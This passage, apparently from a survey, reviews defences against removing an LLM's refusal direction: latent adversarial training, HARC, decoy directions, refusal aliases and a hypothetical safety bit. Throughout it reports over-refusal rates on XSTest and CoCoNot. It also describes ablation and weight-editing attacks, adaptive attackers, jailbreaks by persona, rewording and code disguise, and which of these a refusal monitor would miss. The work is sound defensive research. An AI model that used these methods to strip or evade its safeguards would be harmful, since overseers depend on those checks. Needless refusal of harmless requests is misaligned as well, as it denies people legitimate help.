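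The rise in over-refusal makes sense given how training changes the refusal region. Ablation gives harmful and harmless requests the same projection onto the refusal direction, so a model that learns to refuse harmful requests under ablation has extended its refusal region to a projection that harmless requests share. It then has to distinguish the two by some other feature, and where that feature is less reliable, it refuses harmless requests too.

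Xie and colleagues also tested the defence against attackers who know about it, by recomputing the refusal direction on the trained model and by trying directions built in other ways. In Llama 3, removing two kinds of direction from Wollschläger and colleagues, one at a time, had produced harmful answers 90.6% and 46.8% of the time before training, but produced none afterwards. For a direction taken from a classifier's boundary, the rate fell from 66.9% to 1.3%. This is a reasonably demanding test, but each attempt removed only one direction, and the researchers treated further training by an attacker as out of scope.

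The studies' results conflict on whether to recompute the direction during training. When Xie and colleagues recomputed it, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 75.8% of requests after ablation, whereas Yu and colleagues got 10.4% with a method that depends on recomputing. Xie and colleagues say their recomputed directions were unstable and often failed to control refusal, so the two ways of recomputing may have differed in how well they estimated the direction.

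Yu and colleagues also found that the jailbreaks that still worked on their trained Llama often led it to answer in another language or in slang. They had computed the direction from instructions in standard English, and they suspect that the protection was weaker outside it.

### Disturbing the activations more generally

Training can change how a model represents refusal without targeting the refusal direction. In latent adversarial training, an algorithm searches for the small change to the activations that makes the model behave worst, and the model learns to behave well despite it. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, found that this training concentrated refusal in fewer directions in Llama 2 7B. They took the differences between activations for harmful and harmless instructions and measured how much of the variation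 lay along the main directions.

| Training | Share along the main direction | Share along the top two | Refusal after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety training | 49% | 54% | 20.4% |
| Disturbances to the input vectors | 44% | 49% | 38.1% |
| Disturbances inside the network | 54% | 74% | 16.9% |

The last column shows results after removing from each model a direction computed from its own activations. The difference between 16.9% and 20.4% is small enough to be chance, so disturbing the activations inside the network may not have made refusal easier to remove, but it clearly didn't make it harder. Disturbing the input vectors, which represent the tokens before the first layer, did make refusal harder to remove.

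The order of the results fits the idea that concentration makes refusal fragile. If the shares are fractions of the total squared length, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share along the main direction. That gives about 2.0 for standard training, 2.3 with disturbed inputs and 1.9 with disturbances inside the network. The higher the stable rank, the more refusals the model kept. However, three models could fall in this order by chance, and the differences in stable rank are slight compared with the difference between 20.4% and 38.1%.

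Abbas and colleagues also swapped directions between models. The model trained with internal disturbances resisted the standard model's direction better than its own, so testing it only with the standard direction would have made it look safer than it was. Its own direction was more effective than the others on all three models, which suggests that the training had produced a cleaner version of a signal they share.

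### Coupling harm to refusal

All these methods concern what happens when someone interferes with the refusal signal. But a model can also register harm without refusing, and *HARC* (2026) tries to close that gap. Its training program takes two readings from each harmful prompt: the cosine between the activation at the end of the request and the harm direction, and the cosine between the activation at the template markers and the refusal direction. The penalty is

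max(0, 0.5 − harm reading) + max(0, 0.5 − refusal reading)

A prompt with a harm reading of 0.6 and a refusal reading of 0.1 gets a penalty of 0 + 0.4, so training raises the refusal reading. For harmless prompts, any reading above zero is penalized. Training applies the same penalties to activations from the first 32 tokens of the reply, because signs of harm sometimes appear in the activations only after the model has begun to answer. Another penalty discourages changes in how the model answers ordinary requests.

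The researchers tested each model on four kinds of jailbreak. A judge model rated how harmful each reply was from 1 to 5. The table gives the average rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, not the share of replies that were harmful. The last two columns give over-refusal on two test sets.

| Model | Harm score | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, CoCoNot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 to 0.09 | 10.9% to 3.5% | 7.4% to 8.1% |
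| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.63 to 0.13 | 9.1% to 2.6% | 9.4% to 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.62 to 0.06 | 4.8% to 6.5% | 2.0% to 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.52 to 0.15 | 0.4% to 3.5% | 2.7% to 14.8% |

Average scores on knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction-following changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. In the smaller models, the method lowered harm and mostly lowered over-refusal, a rare combination among defences. In the larger models, over-refusal rose on both test sets, and in Qwen2.5 72B it rose more than fivefold on one of them.

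Coupling accounts for only part of the benefit. Training Llama 3.1 8B on the same refusals with no other penalty raised its over-refusal rate on XSTest to 23.9%. Penalising changes to ordinary answers lowered the rate to 6.5%, and adding coupling lowered it only a little further, to 3.5%. Coupling had a larger effect on harm, lowering the average score on three of the jailbreaks from 0.23 to 0.12.

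"Coupling" may also be too strong a word for the penalty, which pushes both readings up on harmful training prompts but has no term that makes refusal depend on harm. Better evidence of a link is that the harm and refusal directions became more similar in the trained layers. The method did worst where the harm signal was weak. On requests disguised as programming tasks, which the model barely registered as harmful, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell only from 0.35 to 0.29.

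The researchers acknowledge that they did not test *HARC* against attackers who design prompts with the method in mind. They found that further training on about 160 harmful examples was enough to return Llama 3.1 8B to its original behaviour. Their threat model excludes people who edit the network, so there is no ablation result to compare with the others. One would be useful, because harm and refusal directions might be easier to remove together when they are more similar.

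### Hiding the direction

Some defences leave refusal unchanged and make the refusal direction harder to find. They rely on difference-in-means picking up whatever differs most between harmful and harmless prompts, whether or not it is related to refusal.

In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) rewrite a few little-used neurons in the feedforward layers so that harmful prompts also trigger a large decoy shift perpendicular to the refusal direction. Computing the difference-in-means should then mostly find the decoy, and ablating the resulting direction should leave refusal working. Fitting the decoys takes about two minutes on one processor and doesn't require retraining the rest of the model.

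The decoys kept the rate of harmful answers below 10% in six model families under standard ablation. In Llama 3 8B, the rate fell from 85% to 1.8%. Muhamed and colleagues then assumed an opponent who knows about the decoys and adapts to them, and who, in the worst case, got harmful answers to 65% of requests. An automated program that edits weights got harmful answers to 18% of requests, compared with 88.7% when it attacked the undefended model.

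In principle, this defence makes refusal harder to find but no more stable, so methods that train the model to refuse differently should hold up better once the attacker adapts. In the same comparison they did, but only slightly, and the best of them had a worst case of 58%. A low rate under standard ablation is therefore weak evidence of how a model would fare against a persistent attacker, even when the defence has changed how the model refuses. The extended refusals and the method of Xie and colleagues have not yet been tested in this way.

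Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, disguises the refusal signal. The method edits the weights in earlier layers that write the refusal direction so that they write a random substitute, then edits the weights in later layers that read the substitute so that they recover the original meaning.

The benefit was small in Llama 3 8B. On a score where higher means more refusal, ablation lowered the undefended model from about 10 to 5.7 and the defended one from about 10 to 7.8. This was not a severe test, because the undefended model's score stayed clearly positive. In Gemma 2 9B, the defence raised the score after ablation from −16.0 to −1.3, a large gain that still left it negative. The defence also cut accuracy on school mathematics problems from 56% to 34%. Truong recomputed the direction on the defended models, but did not test the defence against an attacker who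 tries to undo the disguise. The method is also useless if the original weights are available, since anyone could work on those instead, and the decoy defence has the same limitation.

### Building a switch on purpose

All of these methods train continuous activations, and none requires the network to make a yes-or-no decision internally. Any sharp threshold is something the network happens to learn. A designer who wanted a switch could add an explicit safety bit, a single unit that can only be 0 or 1, and have later layers produce a refusal for one value and an answer for the other.

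In an ordinary network, the residual stream gives later layers many other ways to detect that a request is harmful, so the bit would not control refusal on its own. The designer would have to restrict what the stream carries, or train the later layers to follow the bit even when the rest of the activation indicates the opposite.

A model with a built-in refusal switch would let researchers check this field's tests against a known answer. Readings of the switch would take only two values, however gradually the wording of a request changed. The number that sets the switch could still be graded, so a small change of wording might flip the switch for a request near the cut-off. The switch would also be easy to locate, and anyone able to edit the network could fix it at one value.

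A working safety bit would show that a language model can refuse through a switch, but not that models without the bit do so. The need to force every other path through the bit reflects how little ordinary training pushes a network towards that arrangement.

### More than one way to comply

Models that have stopped refusing can differ internally, so compliance does not seem to be a single region of activation space. The models that Zhao and colleagues trained to accept harmful instructions still distinguished them internally from harmless ones. Abu Shairah and colleagues made models comply by removing a direction from the weights, and the distance between harmful and harmless prompts shrank by 26% to 38%. The two studies used different measurements, and removing a direction that separates two groups necessarily brings them closer, but the models trained to comply kept a distinction that the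 edited models partly lost.

Jailbreaks produce similar variety within a single model. *HARC* compares three kinds of jailbreak that succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B, using readings taken from a late layer before the model began its reply.

| Kind of jailbreak | Harm reading | Refusal reading |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the model a persona | High | Low |
| Has another model reword the request | Low | High |
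| Disguises the request as code | Low | Low |

Unlike the other jailbreaks, the reworded requests got the model to comply while its refusal reading was high, so a high projection on the refusal direction was evidently not enough to produce a refusal. During the replies, the persona and rewording jailbreaks both had high harm and refusal readings, much like ordinary harmful answers, while the code jailbreak's readings remained different. A monitor that flagged only low refusal readings before the reply would have caught the persona and code jailbreaks but missed the reworded requests.
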